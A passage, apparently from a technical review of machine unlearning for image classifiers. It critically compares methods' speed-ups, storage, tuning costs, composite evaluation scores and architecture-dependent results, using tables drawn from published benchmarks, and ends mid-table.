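| SalUn | 3.19 | 25.02 | 18.04 | 10.66 | 36.80 |
| SCRUB | no result | 5.62 | 2.57 | 3.81 | 4.64 |

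Convolution Transpose appears to be four times more efficient on CIFAR-10 than on FashionMNIST. But retraining ran for 182 epochs on CIFAR-10 and only 50 on FashionMNIST. Dividing the epochs by the speed-up shows that the method took about as long as 10.4 epochs of retraining on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 on FashionMNIST. If retraining on CIFAR-10 had also stopped after 50 epochs, the speed-up would have been about 4.8. Almost the whole difference therefore comes from the baseline. (This doesn't explain every column: on UTKFace, the method took only as long as 3.7 epochs.)

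A retraining baseline that runs for longer than it needs to inflates the speed-up of every method. Authors could guard against this by also reporting the retrained model's accuracy partway through training, for example after half its epochs.

A method's settings also affect its running time. SalUn is random relabelling with a restriction on which weights may change, so a step should take about as long in both methods. Yet SalUn was three times faster than random relabelling on CIFAR-10 and less than half as fast on MNIST. Cadet and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy and resistance to a population attack, without considering time, so the differences probably come from the number of epochs their search selected.

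One row in their full results casts some doubt on the precision of the timings. The original ResNet-18 has a "speed-up" of about 1.1 on every dataset, which would mean it trained faster than the retrained model. It should have been slower, since it trained for the same number of epochs on 11% more images. Either the ratio in that row is inverted or the timings are off by about 20%.

An average speed-up depends on how it is calculated. Cadet and colleagues report an average speed-up of 10.59 for Convolution Transpose over the five datasets. On average, the method takes 12.2% of the retraining time, which corresponds to a speed-up of 8.2. The first figure is higher because averaging the speed-ups gives more weight to the datasets where the speed-up was largest.

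The 2023 NeurIPS competition set a time limit and gave no credit for finishing earlier. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a cut-off at roughly 20% of the retraining time (a speed-up of 5). Each entry had to process 512 models within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per model. In the table above, Convolution Transpose and Masked Small Gradients would both pass a 20% limit on CIFAR-10 but fail it on FashionMNIST, where they took 22% and 30% of the retraining time. A limit set as a share of retraining time is therefore just as sensitive to how long the baseline takes.

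### Storage and preparation

In MUBox, Li and colleagues measured both the storage and the time used to delete 1,000 images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results, with their time ratio converted to speed-up. The NTK method approximates the network by a linear model around its trained weights.

| Method | Share of retraining time | Speed-up | Extra storage (GB) |
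|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.00008 | 12,500 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.004 | 250 | 0 |
| Convolution Transpose | 0.022 | 45 | 0 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 0.024 | 42 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 0.03 | 33 | 0 |
| NTK | 0.046 | 22 | 35.91 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 0.06 | 17 | 0 |
| SalUn | 0.08 | 12.5 | 0.09 |
| Amnesiac | 0.39 | 2.6 | 427.99 |
| SISA | 0.965 | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| L-CODEC | 8.198 | 0.12 | 0 |

L-CODEC took 8.2 times as long as retraining because it selects the weights to change anew for each forgotten image. When the forget set grew to a whole class of 5,000 images, its running time rose fivefold, to about 41 times that of retraining. If running time is proportional to the number of forgotten images, L-CODEC would be faster than retraining only for forget sets of up to about 120 images.

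Amnesiac unlearning needs 428 GB because it saves nearly every weight update from the original training. That is more than 9,000 times the size of the network and about 2,800 times the size of the uncompressed training images. The saved updates hold information about the forgotten images, so the owner would presumably have to delete those parts too.

The paper's table gives a figure of 0.965 for SISA, which means almost no time saved, but its text gives $0.965\times10^{-2}$, which would make SISA about 100 times faster than retraining. The table is almost certainly right, because the text also describes the result as "almost equivalent to Retrain" and soon afterwards gives the number of shards as $10^{-2}$, which is impossible. The experiment used five shards, so each would contain about 200 of the 1,000 randomly chosen images, and SISA would have to retrain all five networks. Li and colleagues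 cite a rule from Bourtoule and colleagues that SISA saves time only when there are fewer than three deletions per shard, which here means fewer than 15 images. To delete a single image, SISA would retrain only one of the five networks, which would be about five or more times faster than retraining them all.

The speed-ups for Convolution Transpose and Masked Small Gradients are much higher here than the 17.5 and 6.8 that Cadet and colleagues measured on the same architecture and dataset. Li and colleagues used the settings from the original competition entries, which left Convolution Transpose with a test accuracy of about 66%, compared with 93% for retraining. Cadet and colleagues tuned the method and reached 81%, compared with 87% for retraining. Part of the extra speed may therefore come from stopping before the network had recovered, although the forget sets and GPUs also differed.

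A method with a zero in the storage column may still need stored data. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and SalUn train on the retain set, so the owner must still have those images and the right to use them. Plain gradient ascent needs only the forget set, which is an advantage if the rest of the data is gone, because retraining is then impossible too.

### Tuning and the break-even point

Published running times normally cover one run with settings the researchers have already chosen. Cadet and colleagues made 300 tuning runs for each method on each combination of dataset and architecture. If unlearning is ten times faster than retraining, 300 runs take as much time as 30 retrainings. For a single deletion request, tuning on this scale would make approximate unlearning far slower than retraining.

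The cost falls if the owner can use the same settings again. Suppose a method needs $n$ tuning runs, has a speed-up of $s$ and then handles $k$ requests, each of which would otherwise require a retraining. Measured in retrainings, tuning and unlearning together cost $(n+k)/s$, and retraining every time costs $k$. Unlearning is cheaper when

$$k>\frac{n}{s-1}.$$

If an average tuning run takes as long as the final one, an unlearning method with 300 tuning runs and a speed-up of 10 takes less total time than retraining from the 34th request onward. With the same number of tuning runs, Convolution Transpose would reach that point at the 19th request on CIFAR-10 and the 87th on FashionMNIST.

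This also leaves out the retrained model that Cadet and colleagues needed for tuning, because they chose settings that brought each method's accuracy close to that model's. An owner with only one request could use the retrained model instead. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues (2024), in *Gone but Not Forgotten*, avoided needing one by looking for settings with high validation accuracy and a population attack score close to 50%. They used 100 runs per method. If each run were 10 times faster than retraining, tuning and unlearning together would take less time than retraining for every request from the 12th request onward. They warn that tuning against a stronger attack could be slow enough to discourage companies from using unlearning.

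Spreading the cost over many requests is reasonable when the model stays the same and later forget sets resemble the one used for tuning in size and type. When Li and colleagues varied the size of the forget set, the test accuracy of amnesiac unlearning and Fisher forgetting changed considerably. L-CODEC preserved accuracy for small deletions from one class but lost it as forget sets drawn from all classes grew. Settings that work for 100 images may therefore fail for 5,000. An owner who regularly replaces the model with one trained on new data may also have to tune again each time. (Tuning can change which method comes out best, too.)

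### Repeated requests

The break-even calculation assumes one retraining per request, but an owner who can wait can collect requests and retrain once for all of them. With a speed-up of 10, unlearning ten requests one at a time takes as long as retraining once for all ten. Approximate unlearning therefore saves the most time when each deletion is urgent. It can also process requests in batches, but this makes the forget set larger.

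Repeated unlearning may gradually damage the model. Grimes and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by deleting a fresh 1% of the training data in each round, starting from the model produced by the previous round. Bad Teacher quickly fell to the accuracy of random guessing, while some other methods kept their test accuracy or even improved it. The results are preliminary and do not cover privacy or running time, but a test with a single forget set would not have revealed the collapse. Cadet and colleagues say they did not study repeated deletion.

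If a method fails after a few rounds, the owner has to retrain, which limits the overall speed-up however fast each round is. For example, if every tenth request requires a full retraining, ten requests take at least as long as one retraining. The overall speed-up then cannot exceed 10, even for a method such as Bad Teacher, which has a speed-up of 250 on a single request.

### Skipping images with little influence

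Unlearning fewer images also saves time. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each training image affects the model's predictions, then leave the least influential ones out of unlearning. The network may have learned nothing from an easy picture of a ship that it did not also learn from thousands of others, in which case removing that picture should change very little.

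Skipping images from both the forget and retain sets cut running time by up to about half. Skipping images only from the forget set saved less time in tests that deleted whole CIFAR-10 classes. Skipping the least influential 60% of that set reduced the average time by 14%, from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds, and forget accuracy stayed at zero.

Estimating the influence takes the most time. The slowest version took 25,537 seconds (about seven hours) on one H100 GPU for CIFAR-10. At a saving of 20 seconds per class, recovering that time would take roughly 1,260 deletions, and CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. A much faster version looks for images whose gradients stayed small during the original training, which takes almost no extra computation if the owner recorded the gradients at the time. It was also better than the slowest version at finding images that a model could classify correctly without having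 trained on them.

There is limited evidence that skipping images is safe for privacy. Population attacks did about equally well whether or not the method skipped images, but such attacks can miss leakage from individual examples. Kleiman and colleagues also used the competition's forgetting score, with only 20 pairs of models, and found no clear difference. Both versions scored about 0.02 on CIFAR-10, which means the attack could already distinguish the unlearned models from retrained ones very easily. The minimum score is zero, so it had little room to fall further.

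## Reading accuracy, attack success and cost together

A useful unlearning method makes the model behave like a retrained one, keeps it accurate and takes less time than retraining. Each is easy to achieve if the others don't matter. In *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a model with a constant output protects privacy but is useless, while retraining protects privacy and accuracy but takes too long.

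The table shows four models that pass some measures but fail the task. They are ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-100 with a random forget set of 10%. The figures for the original and retrained models are from Cadet and colleagues, and the other figures follow from how the models work.

| Model | Forget accuracy near 55% | Retain and test accuracy kept | Attack accuracy near 50% | Faster than retraining |
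|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, left unchanged | No (98%) | Yes (98%, 56%) | No (73%) | Yes |
| Same output for every image | No (1%) | No (1%, 1%) | Yes (50%) | Yes |
| Full retraining | Yes (55%) | Yes (100%, 55%) | Yes (49%) | No |
| Uncertain only on the forget set | Possible | Yes | No (77% or more) | Yes |

*Inducing Uncertainty on Open-Weight Models for Test-Time Privacy in Image Recognition* (Ashiq, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can be made constant without any training. Setting the last layer's weights to zero gives every class the same probability on every image. The paper's own method fine-tunes a model towards equal probabilities only on chosen images and keeps it accurate on the rest. The aim is to stop someone, such as an insurer who runs a skin-disease classifier on a corrupted photograph, from acting on a confident but wrong prediction. Ashiq and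 colleagues say that their method is not unlearning and that they are not trying to match a retrained model.

Such a model could still do well on most unlearning measures. When the probabilities are almost equal, a tiny difference decides the predicted class, so forget accuracy could be anything, including 55%. MIA efficacy could reach 100%, but attack accuracy would reveal the problem, as with SalUn's uncertain predictions on forget images. The model gives the correct class a probability of about 1% for each forgotten image, but must give it more for the 55% of test images it gets right. A single threshold can therefore classify all the forgotten images and at least 55% of the test images correctly, for an average accuracy of at least 77%.

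A model can also pass two forgetting measures without forgetting much. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, Seo, Kim and Han (2024) tried to remove a whole class by fine-tuning only the last layer on a small part of the retain set. On CIFAR-10, forget accuracy and the attack's success rate both fell to 0%, compared with 0% and 37% for the retrained model. If lower is better, this trivial method beats retraining. Comparing it with the retrained model reveals the problem on CIFAR-10 but not on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attack succeeded 18% of the time, against 14% for retraining.

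### The CIFAR-100 results

The benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, first posted in October 2024, compares 18 methods in nine settings, using ResNet-18 on five datasets and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, on four of them. Each method gets the same amount of tuning and has to forget a random tenth of the training data. The population attack compares losses on the images to be forgotten with losses on test images.

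The methods differ most clearly on CIFAR-100, because the retrained ResNet-18 classifies 100% of the retain set correctly but only 55% of unseen images. The table shows most of the results. CF-k freezes the early layers and trains the last few on the retain set. Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (FCS) and Prune-Reinitialize-Match-Quantize (PRMQ) placed first and fourth in the 2023 competition.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | Speed-up |
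|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 | 55 | 55 | 49 | 1 |
| Original | 98 | 98 | 56 | 73 | – |
| Random relabelling | 100 | 55 | 52 | 49 | 3.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 98 | 55 | 54 | 50 | 5.2 |
| Convolution Transpose | 99 | 53 | 53 | 49 | 11.8 |
| FCS | 98 | 54 | 55 | 54 | 3.0 |
| SalUn | 98 | 49 | 51 | 49 | 10.7 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 50 | 53 | 51 | 3.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 98 | 68 | 54 | 48 | 9.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 89 | 59 | 49 | 49 | 12.1 |
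| PRMQ | 97 | 47 | 46 | 50 | 4.3 |
| CF-k | 100 | 83 | 56 | 63 | 5.9 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 91 | 38 | 38 | 50 | 4.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 33 | 24 | 55 | 40.0 |

Gradient ascent is 40 times faster than retraining, but it leaves the model with only 34% retain accuracy. CF-k has perfect retain accuracy because it changed the model very little, and its forget accuracy is still 28 points too high. Masked Small Gradients limits attack success to 50%, but it cuts test accuracy by 17 points. Three other methods, including Fisher forgetting and the influence-based update, produced no usable results here.

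Reading two columns together can also reveal that a measurement is weak. Bad Teacher's attack accuracy is 48%, about chance, even though the model classifies 68% of the forget set correctly and only 54% of the test set. Labelling every correctly classified image as former training data would be right for 68% of the forget images and 46% of the test images, an attack accuracy of 57%. The reported attack did not detect this difference. It uses logistic regression on the loss, which can only apply a single threshold, and that may not suit a method that leaves many forgotten images classified correctly but with low confidence.

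### Adding up the gaps

The most common summary is the *average gap*. Khalil, Setayesh and Li (2025), in *CoUn*, define it as the mean gap to retraining over retain accuracy, forget accuracy, test accuracy and an attack score. Cadet and colleagues instead use *retention deviation*, which leaves out the attack and measures each accuracy relative to the retrained model's:

$$\text{RetDev}=\sum_{S\in\{D_r,\,D_f,\,\text{test}\}}\left|\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_u,S)}{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_r,S)}-1\right|.$$

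They report attack success separately as *indiscernibility*, $1-|2a-1|$, where $a$ is attack accuracy as a fraction. Indiscernibility is 1 when the attacker does only as well as random guessing ($a = 0.5$).

The next table summarizes the CIFAR-100 results in several ways. Retention deviation is as published, and the other columns are calculated from the rounded figures. The product and the average rank are explained below.

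| Model | Average gap (points) | Retention deviation | Product | Average rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.8 |
| Convolution Transpose | 1.25 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 3.9 |
| SCRUB | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 9.6 |
| SalUn | 3.00 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 6.3 |
| Bad Teacher | 4.25 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 7.3 |
| CF-k | 10.75 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 8.3 |
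| Masked Small Gradients | 11.00 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 11.5 |
| Original | 17.50 | 0.85 | 0.53 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 31.25 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 11.8 |

CF-k and Masked Small Gradients have almost the same average gap, but CF-k barely forgot, while Masked Small Gradients damaged the model. *CoUn* reports a milder case, also with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. NegGrad+ and ℓ1-sparse unlearning have average gaps of 1.67 and 1.65. NegGrad+ differs from retraining by 5.8 points on forget accuracy and 0.7 on attack success, while ℓ1-sparse unlearning differs by 0.3 and 5.6. *CoUn*'s own method has the lowest average gap, 1.39, but its test accuracy is 2.7 points below retraining, compared with 0.1 for NegGrad+.

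Sums and averages can also count one fault twice. Under random forgetting, a general loss of accuracy lowers both forget and test accuracy, so both terms penalize Masked Small Gradients. Similarly, CF-k's failure to forget raises both forget accuracy and attack accuracy.

The FRM (forget-retain-MIA) score of Liu and colleagues is a clearer example. For forget accuracy, retain accuracy and the attack, it divides the gap from the retrained model by the retrained model's score. It then adds the three results and takes $e^{-\text{sum}}$, so that 1 is a perfect match. In their test with a random forget set on CIFAR-10, the attack score is within one point of 100% minus forget accuracy for every method, so the FRM score includes nearly the same measurement twice.

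Another problem with dividing by the retrained model's score is that the ranking can depend on which of two equivalent percentages a paper reports for the attack. In that test, the retrained model scored 91.5% on retain accuracy but only 19.6% on the attack, so a two-point gap on the attack counts as much as a ten-point loss of retain accuracy. The paper's own method, ConMU, beat fine-tuning by 0.855 to 0.767, despite losing almost ten points of retain accuracy. If the paper had reported the opposite share for the attack (100% minus each figure), the gaps in points would be the same, but fine-tuning would win by about 0.90 to 0.88.

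Retention deviation has the same weakness, and its scale changes between datasets. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the original model scores 0.16 before unlearning and Convolution Transpose scores 0.14, so by this measure unlearning achieved almost nothing. The original model's deviation there comes mostly from retaining the forget set, while Convolution Transpose's comes from losing accuracy.

*Oracle-gap recovery*, from *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), measures progress from the original model (0) to the retrained one (1):

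$$\text{OGR}=\frac{m(\text{unlearned})-m(\text{original})}{m(\text{retrained})-m(\text{original})}.$$

This score works well for forget accuracy on CIFAR-100, where CF-k's 0.35 and Masked Small Gradients' 1.40 show the direction of each error. It fails for test accuracy, where the original and retrained models are only one point apart and Masked Small Gradients would score 18.

Cadet and colleagues also used a composite score for tuning, choosing settings that minimised the average of three accuracy gaps plus $|2a-1|$, where $a$ is attack accuracy. Moving attack accuracy one point away from 50% therefore adds as much to the score as widening the accuracy gap on a single set by six points. That may help explain why the search selected a version of Masked Small Gradients with an ideal attack score and poor test accuracy.

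### Products and minimums

The 2023 competition multiplied its forgetting score by two accuracy ratios:

$$\text{final score}=\mathcal F\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_u,D_r)}{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_r,D_r)}\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_u,\text{test})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_r,\text{test})}.$$

One very low factor makes the whole product low. On CIFAR-100, gradient ascent would keep only 15% of its forgetting score, and a constant model about 0.02%. Triantafillou and colleagues found that the entry with the best forgetting score lost the most in this adjustment. That entry, PRMQ in the table above, placed fourth and in their version removes 99% of the weights.

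The product still fixes the rate at which a method can trade accuracy for privacy. The forgetting score doubles each time ε falls by 0.5, so a method that lowered ε by that much for every image could lose half its test accuracy and finish with the same score. Few owners would accept that trade. A model that is more accurate than the retrained one also scores slightly higher.

The results depend heavily on how $\mathcal F$ is measured. Triantafillou and colleagues found that methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy could have very different forgetting scores. Cadet and colleagues did not calculate $\mathcal F$, so the product column above uses indiscernibility instead. With this substitution, the untouched model scores 0.53, not far below Masked Small Gradients at 0.63. Bad Teacher scores higher than SCRUB because the product does not include forget accuracy and the attack did not detect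 Bad Teacher's leak.

Taking the minimum avoids trade-offs altogether. In *Unlearning Comparator*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) attack a model through its confidence and its entropy, try 100 thresholds for each, and keep the lowest privacy score. When they fine-tuned a model to forget a class, the usual confidence attack labelled the whole class as unseen after one epoch, but their score was about 0.4. With further training, their score levelled off at about 0.8. The name "worst-case privacy score" slightly overstates how strict it is, because at each threshold Lee and colleagues take the smaller of the two estimates of ε, whereas the competition takes the larger.

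### Ranks and the Pareto frontier

Averaging each method's ranks across the measures avoids the problem of unequal scales but hides how far apart the methods are. The last column of the summary table ranks all 15 methods with results this way, using their gaps from retraining in the three accuracies and the attack, and their speed-up. CF-k ranks above SCRUB, although SCRUB is within five points of retraining on every accuracy and CF-k misses forget accuracy by 28 points. Masked Small Gradients and gradient ascent rank almost level, although one has a retain accuracy of 91% and the other 34%.

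Cadet and colleagues avoid plain ranks for this reason. They cluster the methods into best, average and worst performers in each of the nine settings, then rank them by how often they are in the best group. They also count how often each method is on the *Pareto frontier* for retention deviation and indiscernibility, meaning that no other method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Confuse-Finetune-Weaken, in the table below, placed third in the competition.

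| Method | Best group, retention deviation | Best group, indiscernibility | Times on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Small Gradients | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Convolution Transpose | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| PRMQ | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| SalUn | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| CF-k | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

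Masked Small Gradients is joint first on both measures but misses the frontier in all nine settings. A method counts as joint first if it scores close to the leaders, but it reaches the frontier only if no other method has a better combination of scores. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SCRUB beats Masked Small Gradients by a margin that matters little, with a retention deviation of 0.07 against 0.08 and the same indiscernibility of 0.99. The gap is clearer on UTKFace, where Convolution Transpose has a retention deviation of 0.01 and an indiscernibility of 0.99, against 0.08 and 0.96 for Masked Small Gradients.

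The groups also don't show how far apart the methods' scores are. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the published group averages imply that gradient ascent is alone in the worst group, with a retention deviation of 1.61. That score is so extreme that Masked Small Gradients, second worst at 0.71, is in the average group with Bad Teacher at 0.27. Nor are the groups comparable across datasets. The worst group on FashionMNIST has an average deviation of 0.08, slightly better than the best group on CIFAR-100, at 0.09. Cadet and colleagues conclude that Masked Small Gradients consistently outperforms the others, but given its CIFAR-100 result, it would be fairer to say that it is usually close to the best.

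A method can also be on the frontier without being good. On the rounded CIFAR-100 figures, PRMQ is on the frontier because its indiscernibility is 1.00 and fine-tuning's is 0.99, even though PRMQ's test accuracy is eight points lower. A constant model, which gives the same output for every input, has an indiscernibility of exactly 1, so it would be on the frontier unless another method also scored exactly 1. If speed were added as a third measure, the original model would be on the frontier too, because leaving it unchanged takes no time.

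### One score or several thresholds

The average gap remains common because competitions and software that searches for good settings need a single number to pick the best result, and because a formula fixed in advance prevents authors from emphasising whichever measure favours their method. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) both use the average gap. The former lists running time separately, as Khalil and colleagues do with computing cost.

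But owners have different needs. Liu and colleagues suggest that privacy may matter most in a healthcare application, while accuracy and speed matter more in self-driving cars. Readers need the separate measurements to calculate a score that suits their purpose, because they can't recover those measurements from a combined score.

Separate figures also let readers find mistakes. When Khalil and colleagues deleted half of CIFAR-10, they reported an average gap of 0.90 for NegGrad+, second only to their own method. The printed gaps match the model retrained without 10% of the data, not the one retrained without 50%. Using the correct reference from the same table gives 3.26, the worst result of the six methods. (The scores in that row could themselves be wrong, but then 0.90 is wrong too.)

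Some recent papers report more than the usual four measures. *SUPREME* measures distance from the retrained model separately in weights, outputs, accuracy and loss. *Designing to Forget* (2026) directly compares the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on the test set. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the models' internal features and finds that they differ more on retained images than on forgotten ones.

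Minimum thresholds are the simplest rule for interpreting a longer list of measures. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) checks that a model is still healthy before interpreting its forget accuracy, because a collapse in retain accuracy can reverse the ranking of methods. Even among 170 healthy models, 159 moved further from the retrained model in their internal activations, although 132 moved closer to it in forget and retain accuracy. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) applies a similar idea during unlearning itself, requiring a specified improvement in one objective while doing as well as possible on the other.

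Suppose an owner requires all three accuracies to be within three points of retraining, attack accuracy within two points of 50%, and a speed-up of at least 5. On the CIFAR-100 table, only fine-tuning and Convolution Transpose pass, and Convolution Transpose is more than twice as fast. Random relabelling, which has the lowest average gap, fails only on speed. In the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10, FCS, NegGrad+ and SalUn pass instead. Some of these results are borderline, and the thresholds are arbitrary, but no method passes on both datasets. An owner should therefore check a method on data like their own before relying on an overall ranking.

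The thresholds must also be strict enough to reject the original model. On MNIST, the original ResNet-18 scores 100% on the retain and forget sets and 99% on the test set, with an attack accuracy of 51%. It would meet every requirement above without any unlearning, so either the thresholds need to be much tighter or the dataset is too easy for the test.

A population attack should be used to select methods for further testing. Cadet and colleagues accordingly ran U-LiRA on their strongest candidates, and found that Convolution Transpose and Masked Small Gradients resisted it. They did this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so the result does not cover CIFAR-100, where the difference between retain and test accuracy is much larger and there is more for an attack to detect.

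## Measured differences between MLP, CNN, ResNet and VGG models

Changing the architecture can reverse the ranking of unlearning methods even when the dataset and the size of the forget set stay the same. The clearest example is in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Liu and colleagues who proposed the FRM score. In its CIFAR-10 tests, random relabelling had the best average rank of five methods on LeNet-5 and the worst on ResNet-18.

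Their paper covers all four families, but only LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 share datasets. It trains the MLP on purchase records and VGG-19 on CIFAR-100. The studies in this section compare two, three or four architectures at a time, usually without an MLP, and none trains all four families on one dataset. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* lists the networks used in eight earlier papers on image unlearning. All eight used ResNet-18, two used a VGG network and none used an MLP.

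### From LeNet-5 to ResNet-18

Liu and colleagues deleted a random 5% of the training data from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and averaged the results of ten runs. They report each method's running time and its gap to retraining in test accuracy and in the success of a population attack on the forget set. They don't report forget or retain accuracy. They rank the five methods from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) on each of the three measures, then average the ranks.

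The paper uses "Amnesiac Unlearning" to mean random relabelling, which fine-tunes the model on forget images with random wrong labels, rather than the subtraction of stored updates. USGD is the method from *Unrolling SGD*. IAU, the paper's own method, takes a single step that raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. Both USGD and IAU also add a term to the loss during the original training, so an owner can't apply them in full to an existing model.

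Each cell in the table gives the LeNet-5 result first and the ResNet-18 result second.

| Method | CIFAR-10, test-accuracy gap | CIFAR-10, attack gap | CIFAR-10, average rank | SVHN, attack gap | SVHN, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 0.51 → 5.13 | 3.21 → 64.80 | 1.0 → 3.3 | 1.67 → 20.95 | 1.0 → 3.7 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.38 → 0.98 | 6.11 → 64.93 | 2.7 → 2.0 | 2.17 → 4.26 | 1.3 → 0.7 |
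| USGD | 0.80 → 1.52 | 2.27 → 13.98 | 1.7 → 1.7 | 6.17 → 4.99 | 3.3 → 2.0 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.61 → 1.51 | 8.08 → 24.74 | 3.0 → 2.7 | 4.75 → 5.04 | 3.3 → 2.7 |
| IAU | 1.31 → 0.42 | 5.21 → 20.10 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 2.46 → 3.10 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

Random relabelling did worse on ResNet-18 in both accuracy and privacy. On CIFAR-10, its attack gap grew twentyfold and its test-accuracy gap tenfold. The pattern was the same on SVHN, where the test-accuracy gap rose from 0.04 to 1.64 points. Because the result repeats on a second dataset, ResNet-18 is probably a harder case for this method, at least with the settings Liu and colleagues used.

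Bad Teacher's attack gap rose just as far on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it rose only from 2.17 to 4.26 points. Its average rank on CIFAR-10 improved from 2.7 to 2.0, even though its attack gap became the largest of the five, because it moved from last to second on test accuracy and dropped only one place on the attack. Anyone who read only the average rank would conclude that Bad Teacher suits ResNet-18 better.

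On CIFAR-10, the attack gap at least tripled for all five methods. Because it rose for every method, the increase may have more to do with the attack than with the methods, as the attack may detect more on ResNet-18. On SVHN, only random relabelling's gap rose by more than about two points.

These gaps don't show whether the attacker labelled too many forgotten images as training data or too few. Too few seems more likely for Bad Teacher, because in MUBox the method left a ResNet-18 so uncertain about the forget set that a confidence attack labelled every image as unseen. Liu and colleagues also suspect a Streisand effect for Bad Teacher and random relabelling, but their direct evidence is limited to one forgotten image, for which they show activation maps highlighting the parts of the picture that influence the prediction.

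The paper gives averages without standard deviations. On LeNet-5, the five test-accuracy gaps are within 0.9 points of one another, so random relabelling may rank first there partly by chance. A change in the attack gap from 3 to 65 points is much too large to dismiss as chance.

The ranking of methods changes again on the other two architectures. Random relabelling came third of four methods on the MLP and second of four on VGG-19. USGD had the smallest attack gap on CIFAR-10 with both LeNet-5 and ResNet-18, but the largest on VGG-19, at 68.5 points. The dataset changed along with the architecture, so either or both could have caused these differences.

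### VGG-19 and the attack that kept working

In *Silver Linings in the Shadows*, Sula, Kumar and colleagues (2024) compared four convolutional architectures on the same four image datasets: a small CNN with three convolutional layers, ResNet-18, VGG-19 and the deeper Xception. They used forget sets of 1%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and 20 random initialisations. They trained each model on only a quarter of its dataset (15,000 images for CIFAR-10) because they needed the rest for testing and the attack.

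Sula and colleagues' method, ReMI, starts with an attack network that estimates the probability that an image was in the training data. It then adjusts the classifier to lower that estimate for the forget images while still classifying them correctly. The forget sets include images from every class, chosen because the attack already recognised them as training data with high confidence rather than sampled at random.

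The table shows the percentage of the forget set that a white-box attack still labelled as training data after ReMI removed 10% of the data. This type of attack also has access to the model's gradients. Before unlearning, the percentages were between 83% and 100%. STL-10 is a small dataset of animal and vehicle images.

| Architecture | UTKFace | FashionMNIST | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
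| Small CNN | 10.6 | 36.5 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Xception | 21.0 | 0.2 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| VGG-19 | 59.9 | 26.7 | 52.8 | 50.1 |

Attack success remained highest for VGG-19 on UTKFace, STL-10 and CIFAR-10 at all four forget-set sizes. On FashionMNIST, it remained highest for the small CNN at all four sizes. For ResNet-18, attack success was at most 10% in all 16 tests.

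VGG-19's high scores might only mean that ReMI had changed it less, but the accuracy figures on CIFAR-10 argue against this. With 10% of the data forgotten, VGG-19's test accuracy fell from 72% to 60%, while ResNet-18's fell from 71% to 70%. VGG-19 therefore lost more accuracy and still leaked more. (The paper's text puts the largest drop below 10%, which its own table contradicts.)

Yet when the forget set grew to 50%, VGG-19's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 73% to 75%, and the attack identified only 13.5% of the forget set. Forgetting half the data should be harder than forgetting a tenth, so some of VGG-19's poor results at 10% may come from the settings or from chance. Sula and colleagues attribute the poor results to VGG's lack of skip connections, but the small CNN has none either.

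The results include no attack scores for retrained models, so the table shows how far detection fell but not how close each model came to a retrained one. ReMI also trains the classifier against an attack closely related to the one used to test it, which favours the method on every architecture.

Sula and colleagues did include retraining in their comparison, which used an "efficacy score" that estimates how much information a model still reveals about the forget set. With forget sets of 25% and 50%, ReMI scored best on the small CNN and Fisher forgetting scored best on ResNet-18. The ranking of these two methods again reversed between architectures, but the evidence is weak because the paper treats lower scores as better, even though scoring below retraining, as ReMI often did, isn't necessarily an improvement.

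### ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a transformer on CIFAR-100

The *CoUn* paper by Khalil and colleagues, which uses the average gap, compares methods better because it measures retraining separately for each architecture. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, deleted 10% or 50% of the images at random, and averaged ten runs. Their own method fine-tunes on the retain set with an added contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image. NoT reverses the sign of some of the network's weights. The table gives the average gap in points.

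| Method | ResNet-18, 10% | VGG-16, 10% | ViT, 10% | ResNet-18, 50% | VGG-16, 50% | ViT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
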